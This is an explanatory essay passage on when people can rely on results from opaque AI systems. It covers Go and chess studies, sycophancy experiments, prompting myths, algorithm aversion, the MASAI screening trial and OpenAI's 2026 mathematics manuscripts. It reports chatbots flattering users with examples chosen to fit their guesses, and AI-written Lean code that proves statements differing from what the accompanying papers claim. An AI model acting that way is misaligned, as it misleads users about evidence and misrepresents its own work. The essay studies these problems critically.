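People who copy a program also pick up what it does well. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the move the program would have made. The quality of human play improved markedly after programs overtook the best players in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and these tended to be better than new moves had been in the past.

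The improvement in Go players' moves is likely to be real, but the method probably overstates it. A program judged the moves, so a player who memorised the openings a program rates highest would score well even if the program were wrong about them. Strong Go programs have blind spots, and an amateur exploited one to beat a KataGo program. Better moves also don't show that players understand why the moves work.

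Go players have an advantage over most people who take advice from AI because they can test the alternatives. A player who wonders about a rejected move can try it on a computer as often as she likes and see how the program evaluates it. A manager who follows a recommendation can't rerun the same month without it.

Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas that no person had put into words. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) describes how they looked for these ideas in AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself. They compared AlphaZero's activations when it follows its preferred line of play with its activations when it follows a worse line, and looked for a direction that separates the two, which they call a concept. They kept only concepts that another network could learn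 from examples and that were new compared with human games.

Four top grandmasters then solved chess puzzles that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. The researchers gave them only positions and moves, with no description of the concepts, so the grandmasters learned from results that nobody had explained to them.

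The study tested only four grandmasters, who might have improved on the second set of puzzles simply from practice. They were also among the people best able to work out why an unfamiliar move is good. The study is still the clearest sign that people can learn something true from an opaque network, at least when researchers choose the examples carefully. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) pursue a similar aim for ordinary jobs, with a method that extracts simple rules from records of people's work, which workers can test because the rules are in words.

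### A doctor who misjudges the training data

Careful reasoning doesn't always protect people from false lessons. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) models a doctor who uses a patient's forecast to estimate how well a treatment works. The forecast is based on earlier patients, so it partly reflects the treatment they received. If it gives a cancer patient two months to live, a heavy dose might help if the earlier patients had hardly any treatment, but if they had the heaviest treatment available, the same forecast suggests sparing the patient that treatment.

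In their simulations, survival follows a simple formula, apart from random variation:

survival in months = 12 − 0.1 × weight + effect × dose

The drug's true effect is 1 additional month per unit. Earlier patients who weighed 80 received 12 units on average. The forecasting tool takes a patient's weight as input but not the dose, so it predicts 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months for a new patient of this weight.

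The doctor must choose between 10 and 20 units, and gives the higher dose only if she expects it to add more than five months. Suppose she wrongly thinks that each unit adds only 0.3 months, but knows that earlier patients received 12 units. She would then expect the tool to forecast 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 7.6 months. When it forecasts 16 instead, she can correct her mistake by working out that each unit must add (16 − 4) / 12 = 1 month, so she gives the higher dose.

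Now suppose she is right about the effect but wrongly thinks earlier patients received 30 units. She expects a forecast of 34 months and sees 16, so she concludes the effect is (16 − 4) / 30 = 0.4. Ten more units now seem to add just four months, so she gives the lower dose. The patient loses ten months, although she would have chosen correctly without the tool.

This calculation treats the doctor as certain about the earlier doses. In the full model, she is uncertain about both the dose and the effect, and revises her estimates of both using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. The simulations gave broadly the same result. The tool helped when the doctor was mistaken only about the effect, but some mistakes about past treatment left her patients worse off than they would have been without it. In the example above, the mistake has to be large, because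 the doctor goes wrong only if her estimate of the dose is more than twice the true dose.

The model assumes a doctor who reasons perfectly, already knows most of the formula and sees a single forecast. Real doctors are not like that, and Nyberg and colleagues tested the model only on artificial data, so it shows that this kind of harm is possible, but not that it is common. Because the doctor in the model reasons perfectly, the model also shows that better reasoning can't make up for a wrong belief about where a forecast came from. A hospital could correct that belief by telling its doctors how the earlier patients had been treated, even if nobody could explain the network.

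### A chatbot that supplies the evidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a similar problem with chatbots. A user tells a chatbot about a theory, the chatbot replies with examples that fit it, and the user mistakes the examples for independent evidence.

They tested this with a well-known puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to guess the rule behind them. In their version, all three numbers had to be even. Many people guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by two.

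Examples chosen to fit a user's guess can make her much too sure of it. There are 1,000 possible sequences of three even numbers from 2 to 20, but only eight go up by two. Suppose a user thinks the narrow rule (even numbers that go up by two) and the broad rule (any even numbers) are equally likely, and tells the chatbot that she favours the narrow one. It replies with 8-10-12. If she assumes that it picked this at random from all sequences that obey the true rule, the chance of seeing it was 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one. That favours the narrow rule by 125 to 1, so she should now be more than 99% sure of it. Her reasoning is correct, but her assumption is wrong because the chatbot chose the sequence to fit her guess.

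Other users will state the broad rule and become more confident in it. Batista and Griffiths prove that if people state each theory as often as they think it likely, the average belief does not change. Individual users become more certain, but the group gets no closer to the truth. If the chatbot instead picked sequences at random, 992 out of 1,000 sequences would immediately rule out the narrow guess.

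In the experiment, 557 participants each went through three rounds with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
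| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, where the chatbot had instructions to be enthusiastic and make participants feel clever, 11.8% found the rule.

The clearest difference was between people who saw random sequences and people who used a chatbot without special instructions. The chatbot users found the rule a fifth as often, yet grew more confident. People who saw random sequences were the most likely to drop out before giving a final rating, which may have somewhat distorted this comparison. Whether people saw examples that fit their guess or examples that contradicted it made a difference to how often they found the rule that could easily be due to chance, but the difference in confidence could not easily be explained that way.

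Batista and Griffiths used a number puzzle that takes five minutes, and they say they don't know whether the effect would be weaker or stronger for a person's views on their health or marriage. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2026 paper by Cheng and colleagues, is closer to ordinary life. According to a summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, but increased their trust in the AI. People are therefore unlikely to switch to a less agreeable chatbot without some other reason.

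### Beliefs about prompting

Many people also have theories about how to word a prompt (a request to a chatbot) to get a better answer. Popular advice is to be polite, offer a tip or tell the model that it is an expert. In 2025 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that models tend to do better if users threaten them.

A team at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania has tested such advice since 2025. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 198 very hard science questions, repeating each question 100 times per wording. Politeness improved the answers to some questions and worsened others, but made little difference overall. Later reports found the same for offering the model a tip or threatening it, and that telling a model to act as an expert did not reliably make it more accurate.

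These results suggest how a useless trick could come to seem effective. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time, however the user words it. A user who gets a wrong answer adds the offer of a tip and asks again in a new conversation. The new answer also has a 60% chance of being right, so after 100 such attempts the tip will seem to have corrected about 60 wrong answers. Asking again without the tip would have worked just as often, but she has never tried that.

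Other advice was once right but is now out of date. Asking a model to think step by step used to greatly improve its answers to many questions. The second Wharton report found that it brings little benefit with newer models that already reason before they answer, and makes them slower. Someone who learned from careful tests on an older model that the technique helps a lot would be wrong about these newer ones.

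It is unknown whether many people believe in such tricks because of their own experience. They may just have read about them, much as the participants in the button-clicking chains copied whoever went before them. The Wharton tests also used questions with a single right answer, so they don't cover tasks such as writing a letter, where asking the AI to write like an expert may well change the style.

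People can also be wrong about what a model can do. For *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) collected examples from a workshop with about 45 researchers, then read 500 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot in these conversations had no web access and couldn't run code, but some users sent it web links or seemed to expect it to run their programs.

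Such mistakes affect how carefully people check the results. A programmer who thinks the chatbot has tested its code has less reason to test it herself. One of the researchers knew a developer who asked a model why it had suggested certain code and was sure the answer described how the model had arrived at the code. Such an answer can sound sensible even if the model arrived at the code in a different way.

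O'Brien and colleagues warn that they could only infer these beliefs. Somebody who sends a link to a chatbot may just want to see what happens. Whether the beliefs are wrong also depends on the product and when it is used, since many chatbots can now search the web and run code. This makes wrong beliefs harder to correct, because users may draw the wrong conclusion about one chatbot from their experience with another that looks the same.

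### When people reject the advice

People also ignore good advice from algorithms, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* defines it as a "conscious or unconscious reluctance" to accept algorithmic recommendations. The allocators at Tapestry showed this reluctance towards the simple formula.

Managers at the Spanish fashion chain Zara also overrode software that recommended prices for clearance sales. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied records from seven sales campaigns there and see lack of trust as a major reason people stick to old habits. According to the business school IESE, most managers deviated from the software more often when they had too many recommendations to check. After Zara gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue from their decisions, those who had overridden the software most began to follow it more.

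Overriding an algorithm can be the right decision. For example, a manager may know about roadworks outside a store that the software has no data on. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues examined human changes to prices set by an algorithm and found that these changes can reduce profits, but that their quality varied a great deal.

The same person can trust an algorithm too little and too much. Researchers often measure this by the weight of advice:

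weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why is it so hard for AI to win user trust* gives the example of someone who puts the chance of an event at 25%, hears that the AI puts it at 50%, and changes their estimate to 75%. The weight is (75 − 25) / (50 − 25) = 2, so they moved twice as far as they would have by adopting the AI's estimate. The research it describes also found that some people stopped trusting an AI after a single failure.

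Opacity alone doesn't seem to determine whether people adopt an AI's results. The experiment in *Will We Trust What We Don’t Understand?* found that showing people how a model makes its predictions did not robustly increase their trust. Telling them how the predictions had turned out had a larger and more reliable effect. A working paper by a researcher named Chan, described in Recruiting News Network's *Employees aren't questioning AI advice enough*, found that people sometimes avoid explanations that would make a decision harder or more uncomfortable.

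People also often accept unexplained judgments from each other. Bonezzi (2022) argues that they don't notice this because they imagine how they would decide themselves and assume that others do the same. They find this harder to do with an algorithm, so the algorithm seems more mysterious, even though they may understand the human decision no better. This may partly explain why a colleague's involvement helped at Tapestry. Although the allocators couldn't follow the model, they could imagine what a colleague would have looked for when testing it.

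On this evidence, people are more likely to adopt a result they can't explain if they feel unsure of their own judgment, if colleagues they respect vouch for the system, or if they have seen it do well. They are more likely to reject one if they saw the system fail early on or think they have spotted a flaw in its reasoning. The studies differ too much in their tasks and participants to show which of these factors matters most.

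People can draw a false conclusion from rejecting a result just as easily as from adopting one. A manager who always overrides the software's recommended price never finds out how that price would have done, and each good week will make her more confident that she knows better than the software.

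## When is it reasonable to rely on a result that nobody can explain?

A rule against using anything unexplained would have kept aspirin off the market for most of the twentieth century. Chemists first made it in pure form in 1897. Jonathan Zittrain, who coined the term "intellectual debt", dates the explanation of how it works to 1995, but the pharmacologist John Vane had worked out the main part by 1971. Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making certain substances involved in pain and fever. Doctors used aspirin for decades knowing that it relieved pain but not why, and hardly anyone thinks they should have waited for an explanation.

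### Intellectual debt

Drug companies routinely take on intellectual debt, because they often find drugs by testing substances on mice and keeping the ones that help. According to the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, nobody knows how it works.

Zittrain does not object to relying on a single unexplained result. He thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody can explain how it works, and that if a neural network invents a good pizza topping, nobody ever needs to find out why it tastes good. Unexplained results that work can also be useful because they give researchers something to explain.

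He worries about the combined risk of many unexplained results. Two drugs that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a trial of each one alone doesn't test the combination. A pharmacologist who knows how both work can often guess that they will interfere with each other. If she doesn't know, she has to test them together, and the number of possible tests grows quickly. Ten drugs can be combined in 45 pairs, or in 1,013 ways if a patient may take two or more at once. With twenty drugs there are more than a million combinations. Doctors learn about many of the dangerous ones after the drugs are on sale.

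Computer programs can also interfere with each other, even when nobody has deliberately connected them. Zittrain tells the story of the biologist Michael Eisen, who in 2011 found a used book about flies on Amazon for more than $1.7 million. Each day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other seller set its price at 1.27059 times the first one's, probably because it had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's if anyone placed an order. Both rules make sense separately, but together they multiply the price every day by

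0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $50 book passes $1.7 million after 44 days.

Neither seller needed machine learning for this, as Zittrain admits, so the story is weak evidence about neural networks. It does show that errors are easier to trace when the rules behind them are readable. Eisen worked out both rules from a few days' prices. If two networks had set the prices, he would have seen the same absurd result but might never have found the cause.

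Zittrain therefore wants a kind of balance sheet that records where people rely on unexplained answers. He also wants copies of the data and models kept safe so that researchers can examine them later. He fears that ready answers will draw money and talent away from the research that could explain them.

### What a good trial can justify

The philosopher Alex John London uses the same drugs to argue for relying more readily on opaque systems. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his 2019 argument before disputing it. Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being sure why it works, and patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain it. If an opaque system is more accurate than a readable one, choosing the readable one puts patients at risk. London calls a blanket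 preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless something offsets that risk.

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that people have good reason to believe something if the belief comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not they can explain the process. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing any optics. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations and called it "computational reliabilism". They list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable, all of which people can collect without following the whole calculation: checks of the program against its design and against measurements, tests of whether the results hold when the assumptions change, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgment of experts.

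For a medical network, the best evidence of this kind is a randomised trial, which gives a fair comparison whatever the mechanism is.

Few deep networks have passed a better test than MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious spots on the higher-risk mammograms. *The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026.

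| | With the software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of false alarms was about the same in both groups, and the software reduced the number of readings by 44%.

The cancers found between screenings matter because software that finds more cancers at screening might only be finding ones that would never have made anyone ill. If it finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should turn up between screenings. The difference between 82 and 93 is consistent with that, but it could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show only that the new method was not clearly worse than the old one, and they succeeded.

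On this evidence, a Swedish clinic can reasonably use the software even though nobody can explain its scores. The trial does not show that fewer women will die, or that the software would do as well in a country with different equipment and patients. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because the aspirin molecule has not changed since 1897, whereas a software company can replace a network with a new version at any time. The evidence from the trial then applies to the new version only as far as it behaves like the old one.

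Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that a network may beat doctors on a test set and still not help patients, because doctors misread its output or ignore it. In a study they cite, some pathologists didn't think a tool that points to suspicious areas had to be very accurate, since they would look at those areas anyway. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore do more good, and a prejudice in favor of the black box might itself lead to deaths.

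Hatherley and colleagues are right about test scores, but their point is mainly a reason to measure what happens to patients, whichever kind of model a hospital uses. The MASAI trial went a good way towards that by testing radiologists and software together. Hatherley and colleagues also warn that doctors may refuse to use what they can't understand. Some may, but the allocators at Tapestry accepted more recommendations from the algorithm they couldn't interpret than from the one they could.

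### The patients with asthma

A prediction can stop being reliable once somebody acts on it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes an American project from the 1990s that trained several kinds of models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program, which produced readable rules from the same kind of records, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

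The pattern was real. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they sent pneumonia patients who had asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

Suppose that 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die at home, but only 5% die in intensive care. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly give them a risk of 5%. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a risk below 8%, asthma patients lose the care that made their risk low, and among every 1,000 of them 200 die instead of 50. The model estimates

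P(death, given asthma and the usual care)

but the hospital's decision depends on

P(death, given asthma and treatment at home)

The usual tests would not have revealed this. Testing at a new hospital may expose a shortcut, but this prediction would have held wherever doctors sent asthma patients to intensive care. The model would have had an excellent record until the hospital began to use it. The simulated doctor in the study by Nyberg and colleagues had a similar problem, because the forecasts she used also reflected the effects of earlier treatment.

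The readable rule let doctors see the danger before they sent anyone home. A reliabilist can answer that the hospital should have tested the decision to send patients home rather than the prediction. A randomised trial of that decision would also have exposed the danger, but only after patients in the trial had died.

The network had presumably learned the same pattern. Its developers could have tried to remove it, but they decided not to use the network because it might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. According to the rule, asthma lowers the risk. Being able to read that rule would not have been enough to protect patients, because only someone who knew how the hospital treated asthma patients could see why acting on it would be a mistake.

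### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions. Many instead build an opaque model and add a second program to explain it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the decision for one person in ten.

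Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The company keeps the formula secret. Rudin and her colleagues found a short list of rules that was about as accurate. It predicts another arrest within two years if the defendant

- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
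- has more than three prior offences.

Under the three rules, a defendant can check whether the court has his age right, and his lawyer can argue that 20-year-olds should be treated less harshly. They can't do either with a secret score like COMPAS. But COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret, so the example doesn't show that three rules could replace a deep network.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least where the data come as a table of meaningful quantities such as age and blood pressure. Many researchers assume they are, and Hatherley and colleagues quote the American defence research agency DARPA, which in 2016 described an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability. Results from the pneumonia records support Rudin's view. Caruana and colleagues built a model that adds up a separate curve for each patient characteristic and for some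 pairs of characteristics, so that doctors can look at every curve. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read.

She also has a reason to expect such results. When many different rules fit the data equally well, at least one of them may well be simple. The underspecification that makes a network's test score so uninformative would then make a readable model more likely to exist. It doesn't guarantee one, and searching for the simple rule takes time and skill.

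Images are a harder case because a single pixel means nothing, so even a short formula of pixels would be unreadable. Rudin's group has built networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. A doctor can see which two patches the network matched, but she still has to guess which similarity the match was based on. If a readable model for mammograms missed even one more cancer per 1,000 women, it would miss about 53 more in a programme the size of one MASAI group, and London could fairly ask how the model's readability had benefited those women.

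John Zerilli defends the kind of explanation that Rudin rejects. *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* compares automated decisions with those of a judge who gives a light sentence because she believes the offender is sorry. People judge her reason without asking for a description of her neurons. Zerilli argues that a similar account of a network's decision is often enough, even without describing how the network computed the result, as long as it lets people track what the system does.

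It is important that an explanation reflect what the model actually responds to. "The model rates this patient as low-risk because he has asthma" would meet this condition if the model's answers changed with asthma, and any lung specialist would object at once. Many saliency maps fail it, since they look much the same for a network with random weights. Rudin therefore seems right, as a starting point, that developers should try to build a readable model first and use an opaque one only if it is clearly better in a test of its actual use.

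### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that scientists don't need to know how a network works if it only suggests where to look and the evidence for the result comes from elsewhere. He uses an old distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. For example, a chemist may get an idea from a dream, and nobody will reject it for that reason if her experiments support it.

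One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by its geometric properties, such as the volume of the space around it, and by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. They suspected that the two kinds of property were connected but did not know how. In 2021 a team that included researchers at DeepMind trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometry. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so a connection probably existed.

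The researchers then calculated which geometric properties affected the predictions most. Three stood out, and the mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope. They conjectured that the slope is close to twice the signature and that the knot's volume limits the difference.

What happened next supports Duede's position. The conjecture held in several large collections of knots, yet it was false. The mathematicians constructed knots that violated it, then added another geometric quantity to the formula and proved the corrected version. If they had treated the network's success and the data as justification, they would have published a false claim. The proof doesn't use the network, so a flaw in the network could not affect it.

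Duede does not think every use of AI in science is so safe. He counts AlphaFold's protein structures as results in their own right, which therefore need justification. He also thinks a good record on test data is usually not enough for most disciplines. MASAI compared two groups made similar by random assignment, and an ordinary test set offers no such comparison. Medicine may therefore be no more lenient than other disciplines when it relies on a large trial, even though a trial is also a record of results.

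In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that opacity limits understanding less than a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents, which she calls link uncertainty. She compares two networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of skin as harmless or cancerous. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the network can add to what they understand. The other predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its developers suggested that hormones before birth shape the face. Without independent evidence for that theory, the network's accuracy explains nothing about faces, because the network might have used beards, glasses or the camera angle.

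Her account fits the asthma case well. Doctors could read the rule, but they could not understand it until they knew about admissions to intensive care. Her account also suggests that learning what the second network responds to would not be enough. If it responded to the shape of the jaw, researchers would still need to find out why jaws differed between the groups in those photographs.

### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

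On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased AI model. They concern 372 problems, many of which experts had failed to solve for decades. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI had given its agents about 4,000 problems and published the model's reasoning for only ten of those it solved.

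Mathematics should be the ideal field for opaque discovery, because people can verify a proof without trusting its author. OpenAI supplied many of its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. If the check succeeds and the code contains no added assumptions or placeholders for missing steps, the theorem follows from the accepted axioms. It doesn't matter whether a professor, a network or a random process wrote the code, so Duede's two contexts are completely separate in this case.

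People still have to read the theorem as stated in the code and confirm that it is the one they wanted to prove, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass the check. This is the closest thing in mathematics to Sullivan's link.

The check also doesn't cover the paper that comes with the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. They gave ChatGPT the true statement that

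x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

with a proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong. At x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. They asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, and it produced code that passed the check, but only by using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the successful check as proof that the original argument was sound would have been mistaken.

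They found similar mismatches in a more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a long paper and Lean code. In one step, the paper claims that controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of one function is enough to control *m* derivatives of another. The Lean code for this step requires *m* + 5, so it proves a weaker result. In another step, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

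Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because ordinary mathematical language is ambiguous. But people can still compare a particular paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

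A mathematician who reads the paper and trusts it because the code passed could therefore be right that the theorem is true but wrong about why. The hospital staff made the same kind of mistake when they thought their network recognised diseased lungs, when in fact it recognised the scanner. The mathematician's mistake would matter little to an engineer who only needs the theorem, but another mathematician could lose months if she tried to use the paper's method on a new problem.

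Many of the October manuscripts have no Lean code. Hindustan Times found code for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had it. The first figure is a share of problems and the second a share of results, and OpenAI may also have added code between the two counts. When a manuscript has no code, readers must check the proof themselves or rely on the model's track record.

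That record is hard to judge. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The error was in one manuscript, but the other two used a construction that depended on it, which is a small example of how intellectual debts compound. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total. Some of the revisions only clarified a statement, but the true share with serious errors could still be much higher, because hardly anyone had read the manuscripts yet.

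Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would show what the model can't do. To judge its reliability, mathematicians would also need to know how often it presented a wrong proof as correct.

Checking the papers by hand is slow, and some are barely readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked ChatGPT about the papers, and its answer described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". That is a reason to look at the paper closely, but ChatGPT's verdict is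 also unexplained.

Other mathematicians were more impressed. Infobae reports that Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the release as the start of a new era, and that Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. But Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the other papers if a stranger had emailed them to him.

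Much of the criticism would remain even if every proof were correct. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. Hindustan Times reports that more than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. Martin Hairer, who signed the letter and also advises OpenAI on its releases, says that a problem's importance depends on the new research it leads to and on how much its proof helps mathematicians understand other problems. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't measure either of these. This is Zittrain's worry that answers will crowd out theory, and in mathematics the theory was often the reason for posing the problem.

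On 29 October mathematicians discussed these matters at the Royal Society in London. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading expert on Lean, said that the companies were doing only one part of the job. Three days earlier, OpenAI had claimed that its model had solved part of another famous problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, on which much of particle physics rests, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before it is released. Until then, other mathematicians cannot check the proof or learn from it, and can judge the claim only by the company's record.

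## How is a deep network explained when it is one part of a larger application?

In MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram, and the radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests. To understand why she was not called back, a woman would need to know why the network gave her mammogram 7 out of 10, that only one radiologist read it, and how that radiologist interpreted it. Even a perfect explanation of the score would cover only the first of these.

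Many deep networks are part of an application that also relies on other models, hand-written rules and people. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a website that turns recordings into text. A machine learning model transcribes the recordings, but the site also needs a user interface, a payment system, a database and monitoring software. If a customer's transcript never arrives, any of these parts could be the cause.

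The network's output can also be irrelevant to the outcome. If a bank turns down every applicant with an unpaid court debt, its network's estimate of such an applicant's income has no effect on the refusal, so explaining the estimate does not explain the refusal.

### Soldiers that answer questions

The term "explainable artificial intelligence" comes from work on a computer game for the US Army. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes the game, Full Spectrum Command, which trains officers to command an infantry company. The trainee gives orders to platoons, and the program works out what each of about 120 soldiers should do. It splits an order to clear a building into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building. It then divides the assault by floor, then by room, and finally into movements for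 individual soldiers. Separate software handles reactions such as taking cover.

Many steps separated an order from a soldier's behaviour, so trainees could lose track of how one had led to the other and blame the program for their own mistakes. To help with this, the program let them replay a mission afterwards, click on a soldier and ask him questions from a menu. Van Lent and colleagues wanted the answers to cover the whole path from the order to the behaviour. This was feasible because programmers had written and named every task along the way, which nobody does for the units of a deep network.

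The defence agency DARPA later used the same term for a research programme that ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the programme aimed to create systems that end users could understand and appropriately trust. Eleven teams developed explainable learning systems. A twelfth studied the psychology of explanation but did not manage to build the computational model of it that DARPA had asked for.

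Some of the programme's results cast doubt on its starting assumption that accuracy and explainability conflict. In the presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek, the programme's last manager, describes a technique that checks whether a network is using the same kind of evidence as it did in training. The technique raised accuracy on a set of bird pictures from 82.3% to 85.0%.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. They preferred systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations improved their work only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. Turek also distinguishes developers, who want details that help them fix the system, from regulators, who want to know whether its decisions comply with the rules. A regulator's question is usually about the whole application.

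### Passing credit along a chain of models

Suppose a credit bureau gives each person a score *z*, and a bank uses it to calculate a risk score *s*:

z = x₁ + 2 × x₂

s = z × r

Here x₁ is the number of late payments, x₂ is the number of unpaid loans, and *r* is the amount requested, in units of $10,000. An applicant with one late payment and one unpaid loan asks for $20,000, so *z* is 3 and *s* is 6. The bank compares her with a baseline customer who has no late payments or unpaid loans and asks for $10,000. His *z* and *s* are both 0, so the bank has to explain a difference of 6 points.

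The bank sees only *z* and *r*. It can divide the 6 points between them with Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can change. If *z* changes first, it raises the score from 0 to 3, and *r* then raises it to 6. If *r* changes first, the score stays at 0, because 0 × 2 is 0, and *z* then adds all 6 points.

credit for z = (3 + 6) / 2 = 4.5

credit for r = (3 + 0) / 2 = 1.5

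Telling the applicant that 4.5 of her 6 points come from the bureau's score doesn't help her much, because she doesn't know what went into it. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) proposes that the bureau divide those 4.5 points in proportion to what each fact contributed to *z*. The late payment contributed 1 of the 3 points in *z*, and the unpaid loan 2.

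credit for x₁ = 4.5 × 1/3 = 1.5

credit for x₂ = 4.5 × 2/3 = 3

Together with the 1.5 points for the size of the loan, this accounts for all 6.

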